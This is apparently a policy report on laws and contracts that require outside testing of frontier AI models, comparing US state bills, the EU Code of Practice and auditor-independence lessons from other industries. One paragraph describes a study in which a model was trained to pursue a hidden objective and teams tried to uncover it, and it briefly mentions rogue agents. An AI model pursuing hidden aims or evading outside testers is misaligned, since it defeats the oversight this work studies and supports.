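> An assessor whom the regulator selects shall test a large developer's new frontier model against the regulator's published standard before the developer first uses the model internally, and every six months while it remains in use. The developer shall give the assessor at least 30 days for testing, access to any relevant staff and records, and the model without its safeguards. The assessor shall send its full report to the regulator and publish its conclusions within six weeks. If the model fails, the developer shall stop using it until a new test shows that the developer has fixed the fault. The regulator or an affected person may ask a court to enforce this section. This section applies from 1 January 2028. If the regulator has published no standard by then, the assessor shall use the one in the schedule.

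Many legislators would find this too strict, and a 30-day wait before any internal use could slow research badly. A campaign with less support could propose a smaller duty that replaces the test with a yearly audit and still covers all eight parts.

A complete clause can also leave out a serious hazard. In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory in the Accord's programme, and killed at least ten people. The inspectors had not checked the boiler because the Accord did not cover boilers until later.

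### Contracts in place of a statute

The Accord bound companies without legislation, which is attractive when Congress can't agree. Buyers, insurers and investors all have contracts with AI developers and could, in principle, make outside testing a condition of those contracts.

Buyers of frontier AI have the best precedent, but they are in a weaker position than the clothing brands were in Bangladesh. There, a few hundred brands bought from thousands of factories that badly needed their orders. Frontier AI has few sellers and a great many customers, so a developer can do without most individual customers. Governments, banks and cloud companies are big enough to insist on conditions, especially if they do it together. But a customer usually negotiates over the product it buys. It would have to ask specifically for tests of models the developer keeps for itself, and it may not care enough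 to pay more for those tests.

The history of shipping suggests that insurance can either enforce safety or weaken it. Glover notes that New York underwriters had issued rules on stowing grain since 1860. Owners had to follow them to get their cargo insured, so this private safety duty carried an effective penalty. But insurance could also make owners careless. In 1884 Chamberlain told Parliament about 12 shipping businesses that bore some or all of their own losses. They lost 1 man in 840 to wrecks, while the rest of the steam fleet lost 1 in 148, according to The Spectator's *Mr. Chamberlain and the Shipowners*. One ship worth £6,000 was insured for £9,000, and its shareholders made a 24% profit when it sank.

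The Spectator concluded that five in six of these deaths might be avoidable if owners bore the loss. That estimate is too optimistic, because businesses that could afford to insure themselves were probably larger and may have had better ships and crews. Still, the figures suggest that insurance helps only when the insurer checks the risk and the owner bears part of the loss.

Catastrophic AI risk creates a further problem because insurers cap their payouts. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion and a disaster would cost $100 billion. A test that reduces the chance of that disaster by 1 in 1,000 is worth $100 million to society but only $1 million to the insurer. If the test costs $5 million, the insurer has no reason to demand it. Insurers can also decline to cover AI liabilities. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators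 to let them exclude these liabilities from some policies.

Investors can bargain before they hand over the money, when a developer needs them most. Their contracts can include an outside check. Under the terms Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built artificial general intelligence, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on whether it had. But the panel was meant to protect a commercial interest. An investor that profits from an early launch also has a reason to oppose a test that could delay it, and the two sides can agree to drop the clause whenever it suits them both.

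This is why it mattered that unions signed the Accord. They represented the people in the buildings, and the brands could not release themselves from the contract without the unions' agreement. A testing contract for AI would need a similar party, perhaps an employees' organisation or a foundation set up by campaigners, with money for lawyers and a right to see the results. Developers would have to agree to this, and they have less reason to than brands had in the weeks after Rana Plaza. A contract would also not cover any developer that refused to sign. The Accord could put pressure on factories that had not signed it, because its members bought their clothes. Companies that supply chips or computing power have comparable leverage over AI developers, but several have invested in the developers they would have to cut off.

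## Getting the testing clause through a legislature

A contract cannot bind a developer that refuses to sign it, so campaigners for outside testing keep asking legislatures to require it. Since 2024, at least five American state bills have contained an outside-testing clause at some stage. By December 2026, only the Illinois clause had become law. A bill can pass under its old name and with its old sponsor after legislators have removed the clause, and reporters often miss the change. Comparing the successive official texts is the surest way to check whether the clause is still there.

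### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The lead auditor would have had to sign a report listing any breaches and assessing the company's internal controls.

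Three advocacy groups, including Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored the bill. Elon Musk, many Hollywood actors and more than 100 employees of AI companies supported it. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. They argued mostly about who would be liable for harm and what would happen to open models, and much less about the audit.

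Anthropic asked for changes to the bill and got many of them. Wiener dropped a planned new regulator and limited the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. The bill still contained the audit clause when the legislature passed it in August.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it selected models by size and cost and so could miss smaller models in dangerous uses, but he did not object to audits. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants* recounts that he then asked a group of AI researchers for an alternative, and that their report called for more transparency and independent scrutiny. The report recommended third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute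 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, included a yearly outside audit in its July 2025 text, but the legislature passed the bill in September without that clause. The clause had seemed to have a better chance this time, because the governor's own experts had recommended audits and the requirement would not start until 2030, giving companies more than four years to prepare. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

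City & State New York (2025) reports that SB 53 became law after significant changes requested by AI developers. Industry pressure is therefore a likely reason the bill lost its audit requirement, though the outlet does not single out that clause. Wiener kept the duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and the bill became law, which his earlier, stronger bill had not.

### What happened to New York's audit clause

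Two published accounts of New York's RAISE Act contradict each other, and the official texts show that both are wrong. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the state passed an audit requirement and then quietly removed it after months of negotiation. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* lists third-party audits among the duties in the bill that went to the governor.

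Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill on 27 March 2025. This version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did require a yearly independent audit, in wording very close to SB 1047's. The Attorney General could have seen the auditor's full report on request. The maximum fine for a first breach was 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, so a company that had spent $1 billion could have owed $50 million.

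The next version available for comparison, the New York State Senate's amended text of 9 June, has no audit clause. The legislature passed that version on 12 June, according to the voting history on Open States. The clause was therefore removed within 11 weeks, while the bill was still with the Senate's technology committee and before either house had voted. MultiState also says that an amendment removed the clause before passage.

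Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's other main sponsor, had wanted the audit. His memo introducing the bill listed four things AI laboratories needed to do, including having a third party review their safety plans. The bill's texts show when the audit was removed, but not what Bores got in return.

Governor Kathy Hochul weakened New York's RAISE Act through a second bill. In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes another one changing it. Hochul opened the negotiations with a proposal almost identical to California's SB 53, City & State New York reports. She removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fines fell from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amending law replaced the whole of the original article. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to AI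 Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026).

The audit requirement had already been removed when Governor Hochul began negotiating, so campaigners who blame her for its absence would prepare for the wrong stage of the process. A group that wants to protect such a clause has to read each new committee text on the day it appears.

### Illinois

SB 315 began in January 2025 as a bill about predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act SB0315*. On 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, filed an amendment that replaced the entire text with a frontier AI law. This saved time because the old bill had already been through the early stages. The House passed the new version 16 days later.

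The bill was part of a package of eight. Legislators were trying to create a national standard by passing similar laws in several states, as industry lobbyists had urged, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The audit requirement was the main addition to the template from California and New York. Its wording in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* of 11 May 2026 nearly matched the clause New York had dropped a year earlier.

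WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* reports that Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, argued for the audit by complaining that AI companies "grade their own homework". Anthropic supported the bill and praised its "enforceable accountability". OpenAI also supported it, although it had previously pushed for legal protection from liability for its models, according to Clawdbytes' *Illinois lawmakers just passed America's strongest AI safety bill* (2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told WIRED that the company's AI policy now centred on passing a series of similar state laws.

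TechNet, a trade association, fought the audit. Three other associations, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the bill, arguing that an audit was premature without certified auditors or agreed methods. The associations' opposition was less persuasive because two of the companies the audit would cover had said they could accept the requirement.

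Edly-Allen filed a second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) on 19 May. It made some parts of the audit weaker and others stronger.

| | 11 May text | 19 May text |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| What the auditor reports | Any instance of noncompliance | Whether the company "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| What officials can see | The report, with redactions only where federal law requires them | The report, with redactions for trade secrets, security and other reasons |
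| Who may audit | Any third party that follows best practices | A competent auditor with no financial interest in the company and no pay that depends on the result |
| Federal law as a substitute | Could replace the state's incident-reporting duties | Could replace the whole Act, but only if the federal law also requires comparable audits |

The governor signed the Act with all of the 19 May terms in the table. Developers gained an extra year, more room for small breaches and more control over what officials see. The last change was the most serious loss for supporters, because only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, and the final text lets a company black out parts of the report before that office reads it. The Act does exempt unredacted reports that officials hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some.

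The new rules on who may audit addressed some of the critics' objections. John Curran, who had complained that his neighbour could be an auditor, became a co-sponsor on 27 May, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The condition on federal law also protects the audit requirement, because a developer cannot avoid it by following a federal law that requires only disclosure.

The Senate adopted four amendments on 21 May and passed the bill the same day by 52 votes to 5. All five opponents were Republicans, the Daily Herald reports. In the House the closest vote was procedural. Members suspended one of their rules by 66 votes to 29 on 25 May, a committee approved the bill 12 to 0 the next day, and the full House passed it 110 to 0 on 27 May. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July, but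 the signing ceremony was on a Monday, which was the 6th.)

A developer that fails to get an audit can owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same limits apply if it breaks its own safety framework or misleads the public about its compliance. For the smallest company the audit requirement covers, with annual revenue just above $500 million, a $1 million fine is about 0.2% of that revenue. A bad audit result carries no fine by itself. The Attorney General would have to sue the company and show that it had broken the law.

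Because the audit checks a company against its own safety framework, it can enforce outside testing only where the company has promised some. Suppose one developer promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will spend three weeks testing whether each new model can help someone make biological weapons. If the developer skips a test, the auditor should report it. But if another developer's framework says only that it "may" ask outside experts for advice, that developer can release models without asking anyone, and the auditor will have nothing to report. The Illinois General Assembly text requires every framework to describe how the company approaches the use of third parties, but it sets no minimum amount of outside testing.

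NYU Stern's researchers found vague commitments in several frameworks that laboratories had already published. They still think the modest audit is worth having, partly because a stricter one would depend on safety benchmarks that experts dispute. That is a fair defence of starting with compliance, but Illinois could then get a full set of clean audits without anyone outside the companies testing a model.

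### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts Senate went further two months later. Its proposal would require outsiders to evaluate the most capable models for catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. A separate yearly audit would check compliance, as in Illinois. According to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), the evaluators would judge the danger themselves instead of relying on the developer's guidelines. Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development.

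Massachusetts Senator Barry Finegold sponsored the AI provisions. The Senate had an earlier stand-alone bill on frontier AI, *Senate No. 2630*, but the new rules were part of a $575 million economic development bill. That bill already required safety frameworks when it reached the floor. Senators then added the audits and the testing every four months through Amendment 471, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate Passes Economic Development Bill Investing in Housing, Research, and Responsible AI* (2026). Other amendments dealt with happy hour, concert tickets and armed robots. The Senate passed the package just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

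OpenAI and Anthropic had been on the same side in Illinois but split over the Massachusetts proposal. Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", while Google and OpenAI opposed it. On 18 and 19 August OpenAI wrote to Finegold and the negotiators, asking Massachusetts to copy Illinois, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months.

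Fowler's comparison describes the difference well, though a supporter could also use it. A car inspection is enough when regulators already know which parts tend to fail. Nobody knows this about frontier models, which is a reason to examine them more closely.

OpenAI also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the risks legislators fear. This argument is less convincing, because the evaluations would run on a fixed schedule. A company could release a model between them, and the state could not block a release over a bad result. Evaluations could still cause some delay if they occupied the staff who prepare releases, or if a company held a model back to avoid an embarrassing finding. But the schedule also has a weakness in the other direction, since a company could release a model the day after one evaluation and have nearly four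 months before the next.

OpenAI's letters show how a first law can limit the next one. In May, the Illinois audit requirement was the strongest duty in the country. By August, OpenAI was citing it as the standard to argue against a stronger duty. If advocates accept a modest clause as a first step, opponents will probably argue that nothing further is needed.

The House had passed its own version of the economic development bill on 8 July, by 148 votes to 2, without any frontier AI rules. Representatives could have added some through the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*, which contained similar text. Governor Maura Healey's original proposal had none either. On 30 July each chamber named three members to a conference committee, which tries to merge the two versions into one bill. Finegold is one of the six.

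The legislature used to treat 31 July as a hard deadline in election years. New rules allow formal sessions on conference bills after that date (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*), so the proposal could still pass. On 3 December the talks were still stuck. The House budget chief, Aaron Michlewitz, said legislators might not finish all 12 bills then in conference, while his Senate counterpart was optimistic (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Both chambers must agree on a text by 5 January 2027, because a new legislature starts the next day and unfinished bills do not carry over.

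Putting the testing clause in a large package helped it pass the Senate, because few senators would vote down money for research and housing over one AI amendment. But the package also contains disputed measures unrelated to AI. It would allow two-family homes on almost all residential land and change a tax rebate law that voters had approved. If the negotiators cannot agree on these measures, the testing clause will fail with the rest of the package.

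### The EU's Code of Practice

The European Union took a different route to outside testing. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, is in this category. The Act does not require outsiders to do the evaluating. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply.

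Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants commented. The first draft, in November 2024, described outside testing only in outline. The March 2025 draft would have committed signatories to obtaining an independent assessment of a model's systemic risks before release. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which later opposed the Illinois audit, complained that these assessments were burdensome. AI safety researchers and civil society groups pressed for mandatory third-party testing. Two watchdog groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the Commission of giving the large developers better access to the drafters than everyone else.

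The final Code, of 10 July 2025, kept outside testing but narrowed it. Signatories undertake to have qualified independent evaluators test the model, in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process or was already on sale. The company can use its own earlier model for the comparison.
- The company looked for qualified evaluators early, for example with a public call lasting 20 working days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

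The clause survived industry's efforts to remove it, though industry's critics could not make it unconditional. The exception for similar models is sensible in principle, since testing every small update from scratch would waste the time of scarce evaluators. But the company itself judges whether a new model is similar enough, before any outsider has seen it. The exception for companies that search for an evaluator and fail to find one would matter less if evaluators were plentiful.

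OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the Code went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act, but it can propose another way of doing so. The European Commission could start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began to apply. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. In December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, so it was too early to tell whether it would challenge a company that claims an exception.

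### How the three duties score

The ship and factory cases suggested eight parts of an enforceable duty, which provide a rough way to compare duties. A duty scores 2 points for each part it fully provides for, 1 for each part it partly provides for and 0 for each part it leaves out.

| | Illinois | Massachusetts Senate text | EU Code with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | 0: mostly the developer | 1: the law defines catastrophic risk, and evaluators judge it independently | 1: the Code lists risks and methods, but the developer decides what is acceptable |
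| Trigger | 2: every year | 2: every 120 days | 1: before release, with exceptions |
| Who chooses the tester | 1: the developer, under independence rules | 1: the developer hires an independent evaluator | 0: the developer, which may go without after a failed search |
| Access | 1: all materials "reasonably necessary" for a compliance audit | 1: "in-depth" testing, in the Senate's summary | 2: adequate access, which can include a version with fewer safeguards |
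| Who sees the result | 1: a redacted report for officials and the public | 2: findings are public | 1: mainly the Commission's AI Office |
| What follows a failure | 0: recommendations, with no duty to fix the model | 0: the state cannot halt development | 1: the Commission can order restrictions |
| Who can enforce | 1: the Attorney General only | 1: the Attorney General | 2: the Commission, with large fines |
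| Start date | 2: 1 January 2028 | 0: none unless both chambers agree | 2: in force |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 10 |

The rows are more useful than the totals, because adding up points hides how a single weak part can undo several strong ones. Massachusetts would require far more testing of models than Illinois, and the two tie only because the Massachusetts duty is not yet law. The EU comes first, yet a company that qualified for one of the Code's exceptions could comply without any outside tester.

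Legislators have been more willing to require a test than to decide what happens when a model fails it. None of the three attaches an automatic consequence to an outside tester's finding. In Illinois and Massachusetts, the model can stay in use after a bad report. The EU leaves the next step first to the developer and then to officials, who may or may not act.

### Why some clauses survived

| Clause | Position of developers | First tests or audits | What became of it |
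|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Most opposed the bill; Anthropic was lukewarm | 2026 | Passed, then vetoed with the bill |
| SB 53, California | Anthropic backed the final bill | 2030 | Removed before passage |
| RAISE Act, New York | Industry lobbied against the bill | 90 days after enactment | Removed before passage |
| SB 315, Illinois | OpenAI and Anthropic in favour | 2028 | Enacted |
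| Massachusetts | Anthropic in favour; OpenAI and Google against | Undecided | In conference |
| EU Code | Most signed; Meta refused | 2025 | Adopted with exceptions |

Public campaigning explains little of this pattern. SB 1047 had the most famous supporters and the loudest public debate, and it failed. The Illinois House passed its audit unanimously 16 days after the new text appeared, before the summer's rogue agents and resignations had caused alarm. The audit's advocates mostly worked through legislators. General worry about AI may still have made members reluctant to vote against it, but legislators in other states had heard the same worry and dropped their audits.

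Support from developers better fits the pattern of where audit requirements became law. Illinois is the only state where two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, openly backed a bill that still required an outside audit, and the only state that enacted such a requirement. With both companies in favour, the trade associations could hardly tell legislators that the law would drive the industry away.

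But the companies may have supported the clause because it required little of them. Anthropic had already promised outside reviews of its own framework, so the law would mainly extend that burden to its rivals. OpenAI opposed the Massachusetts clause, which would have required much more. If developers support only the duties they find easy, their support predicts which clauses pass but is not evidence that campaigners can get a demanding one passed by winning a company over. Anthropic's position in Massachusetts is some evidence against this pessimistic reading, though it may also expect frequent evaluations to be harder for its competitors.

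The audit clause's wording clearly came from earlier bills, since almost the same clause appeared in SB 1047, the first RAISE bill and the first Illinois text. But the clause failed twice before it passed, so having a model to copy cannot fully explain its success. The template for the rest of the Illinois law was probably more useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that three leading state bills shared a core set of policies, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing safety frameworks. California and New York had enacted that core by May 2026, so Illinois legislators could offer developers rules they already had to follow, with the audit clause as the only addition.

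A late start date is the easiest concession for campaigners to make, but there is only weak evidence that it keeps a testing clause in a bill. SB 53's audit requirement was removed even though it would not have started until 2030. In Illinois, a Senate committee approved the text with a 2027 start by 13 votes to 0 a week before Edly-Allen filed the one-year delay, so the bill evidently did not need the delay to get out of committee. The delay may have helped to keep OpenAI's support or to soften opposition in the full Senate.

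Governors' influence over testing clauses deserves more attention than it usually gets. Newsom had vetoed one bill with an audit, so California legislators had reason to be careful with the next. In New York, Hochul wanted California's text. By the time both houses had passed the Illinois bill, Pritzker had promised to sign it. Governors' influence explains the outcomes in the three states fairly well, although New York's bill lost its audit six months before Hochul's negotiations ended, so she could have caused that loss only if the sponsors gave way in advance.

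### What six cases can show

Six cases can disprove a general rule more easily than they can establish one. SB 1047 shows that a loud campaign doesn't guarantee a law, and SB 53 shows that a distant start date doesn't guarantee that a clause will survive. Illinois had company support, a template, a delay and a willing governor all at once, so nobody can tell which of these were necessary.

The cases are also not independent. The same companies and several of the same advocacy groups took part in most of them, and each legislature could see what had happened to the previous bill. OpenAI's support in Illinois may have depended on the veto in California, which gave the company time to decide what kind of state law it preferred. The list also omits bills whose sponsors were afraid to propose an audit, and these might show that developers' opposition takes effect even earlier than the drafts suggest.

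Massachusetts is the only one of the six still undecided, and it will be settled by 5 January. If the negotiators keep the four-monthly evaluations, opposition from Google and OpenAI will not have been decisive. If they replace them with a yearly audit, OpenAI's request to copy Illinois will have succeeded. If the whole package fails over zoning or tax rebates, the result will provide almost no evidence about outside testing, and Finegold will have to start again with a new legislature.

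## Choosing, paying and equipping the tester

Under the Illinois audit requirement, the developer hires and pays its own auditor. Most private inspection works this way, including laboratory tests of American toys. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no audit market in which the audited company did not hire its own auditor.

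This gives even a fairly honest tester a reason to be lenient. Suppose a testing firm makes $1 million a year in profit from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing the firm that contract, honesty costs it $2.5 million on average. If a falsely favourable report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the firm $20 million in lost business, leniency costs it only $1 million on average. Raising the chance of exposure to 20% would increase the average cost of leniency to $4 million, making honesty the more profitable choice.

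Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both bar developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result of the audit. This prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules required audit teams to have scientific qualifications and be recertified every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and let the regulator disqualify auditors who cheated. Yet factories could reportedly buy an audit for $200 to $300, less than the measurements cost. Some auditors probably took no measurements at all.

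Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 factories at random for the new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. For two years, 2009 and 2010, the new system worked like this:

1. A lottery assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, about $900. Factories in the old system reported paying about 24,000.
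3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at factories in the old system, which the auditors there did not expect. Those auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors had reported 73% of factories as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, but the engineers found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

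Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The fall was mostly in water pollution and came almost entirely from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator usually responded to violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where a factory exceeded it tenfold. Honest reports therefore changed factories' behaviour mainly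 where a serious penalty was likely.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution in the new group jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not introduce it at random. They also warn that the engineers might have begun colluding with auditors had the system run longer. About 30% of factories in both groups submitted no audit in the first year, which changing the auditors' incentives can't fix. Still, the regulator found the results convincing enough to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015.

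### What an AI law could copy

A regulator could assign testers to AI developers and pay the testers from a levy on the industry. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a fee to fund a federal register, so adding a testing levy would not be unusual. The testers' pay has to cover the cost of the work, or they will skip some of it.

Back-checks would be easier for AI than for factories in one respect. A developer can store an exact copy of a model, so a second tester can repeat the first one's work months later, whereas a factory's waste water changes from day to day. But two competent testers may disagree about how dangerous a model is, and no laboratory reading can settle the argument, which makes an accuracy bonus hard to design.

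A regulator could instead plant a fault in a model and see which testers find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. A regulator could set similar exercises before giving a tester any real work, and repeat them every year.

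The small number of firms is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, while the top tier of the FRONTIER Act might contain five developers and have only a handful of testers. If there were four testers and two had business ties to a developer, the lottery could only choose between the other two. The testers would also know one another, and a firm back-checking a rival might go easy on it because the rival would be checking the firm's work next year. A government team could do the back-checks to avoid this.

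Yearly lotteries would also waste time, because a tester may need months to learn how a laboratory works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex businesses. A single three-year term that the developer can neither end nor renew would keep most of the lottery's benefit.

Duflo and colleagues point out that a small market of testers still needs a regulator, although some people expect it to police itself because each tester has a valuable reputation to lose. They accept that having few testers can help, but say American experience at the time showed it was not enough. They were writing soon after the financial crisis, in which the few large credit rating agencies had given high ratings to bad mortgage investments.

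### Peanuts and breast implants

In March 2008, an auditor from AIB International rated a peanut plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior". The plant's owner, the Peanut Corporation of America, had hired AIB and knew when the auditor was coming. According to the New York Times, the auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not realise that peanuts could carry salmonella. Within a year, officials had traced a salmonella outbreak to the company's products. The outbreak made 714 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. The company had shipped some products after its own tests found salmonella in them.

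Nestlé had sent its own inspectors to the Blakely plant in 2002 and decided not to buy from it. Nestlé's inspectors worked for a customer that would suffer if the peanuts were bad, while AIB worked for the seller. But who pays doesn't fully explain the difference, because Georgia's state inspectors also visited in 2008 and found only minor problems.

Congress responded with the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011. It set minimum inspection frequencies, required companies to write plans for controlling hazards and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to order food recalls. The Act also created a system of accredited private auditors for foreign suppliers. These auditors must visit unannounced and tell the FDA at once if they find a serious danger. American plants like the one in Blakely do not have to hire a private auditor, so Congress evidently trusted public inspection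 more.

The European failure lasted longer. From 1997, TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. From about 2001, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone. TÜV announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then about 300,000 women worldwide had PIP implants.

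TÜV said that PIP had deceived it and that testing the gel was not its job. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices unless they had evidence of a fault. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

The European Union now requires certifiers of higher-risk medical devices to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. It also tightened the requirements for certifiers, and fewer remained. In 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to move older devices to the new system, partly because the certifiers could not keep up. Strict licensing of AI testers could cause the same kind of delay.

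### Government, licensed bodies or accountants

Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing systems, mostly in high-risk industries, to work out who should test advanced AI. They recommend that government bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require looking inside the model. Their reasons are that the risks are high, the information is sensitive, and developers' claims are expensive for outsiders to verify. Private firms under public supervision could audit a company's management and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for the government's share of the work, as in nuclear safety.

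This division is sensible, though it depends on the government wanting to test. A public tester doesn't risk losing clients, but it still answers to politicians. When they keep the testing rules secret, as the White House did in August, outsiders can't judge the tester's work.

Accounting firms are well suited to compliance audits like the one in Illinois, but they have a mixed record on independence. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, which collapsed the next year after an accounting fraud. In 2002 Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, a form of back-check. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the financial regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

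The board estimated that about 46% of the audits its staff inspected in 2023 had serious gaps in the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. The board chooses some audits because they are riskier, so the figure for all audits is probably lower. Even so, these gaps occurred in a profession with detailed standards and a century of practice, both of which AI testing lacks.

Licensed private bodies fall between public testers and accounting firms. They can hire specialists whom an accounting firm lacks, but they need clients, so the licence has to protect against pressure from those clients, as a public tester's independence otherwise would.

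### The licensing rules on offer

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act would set different rules for the yearly auditor of a large developer and the licensed verifier of a very large one. The auditor needs no licence, but it must be competent, and neither it nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict its note-taking. The verifier must satisfy the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry, and it must report where its money comes from. A developer can impose security rules on the verifier only if they are reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect secrets.

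| | Yearly auditor | Licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The developer | The developer, from the licensed bodies |
| Who receives the report | The developer, which then publishes a redacted copy | The government and the developer at the same time |
| Limits on access | The report must describe what the auditor reviewed | The report must describe any material limit |
| Conflicts of interest | The report must list them | The lead assessor must certify that there are none |
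| Loss of status | Not covered by the audit clause | The government must revoke the licence if independence fails or methods become obsolete |

Sending the verifier's report to the developer and the government at the same time is a good rule, because the developer cannot ask for changes before the government sees it. The rules for the auditor are muddled, because one clause has the developer send officials a redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts.

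The bill lets the developer choose the tester in both cases, so it copies only part of the Gujarat reform. It tries to deter dishonesty with the threat of losing a licence. Gujarat's auditors already faced that threat under the old system, and it did not keep them honest. The threat might work better here because the Commerce Department would have only a few verifiers to watch. But the department would be reluctant to revoke a licence if that left a developer without a verifier.

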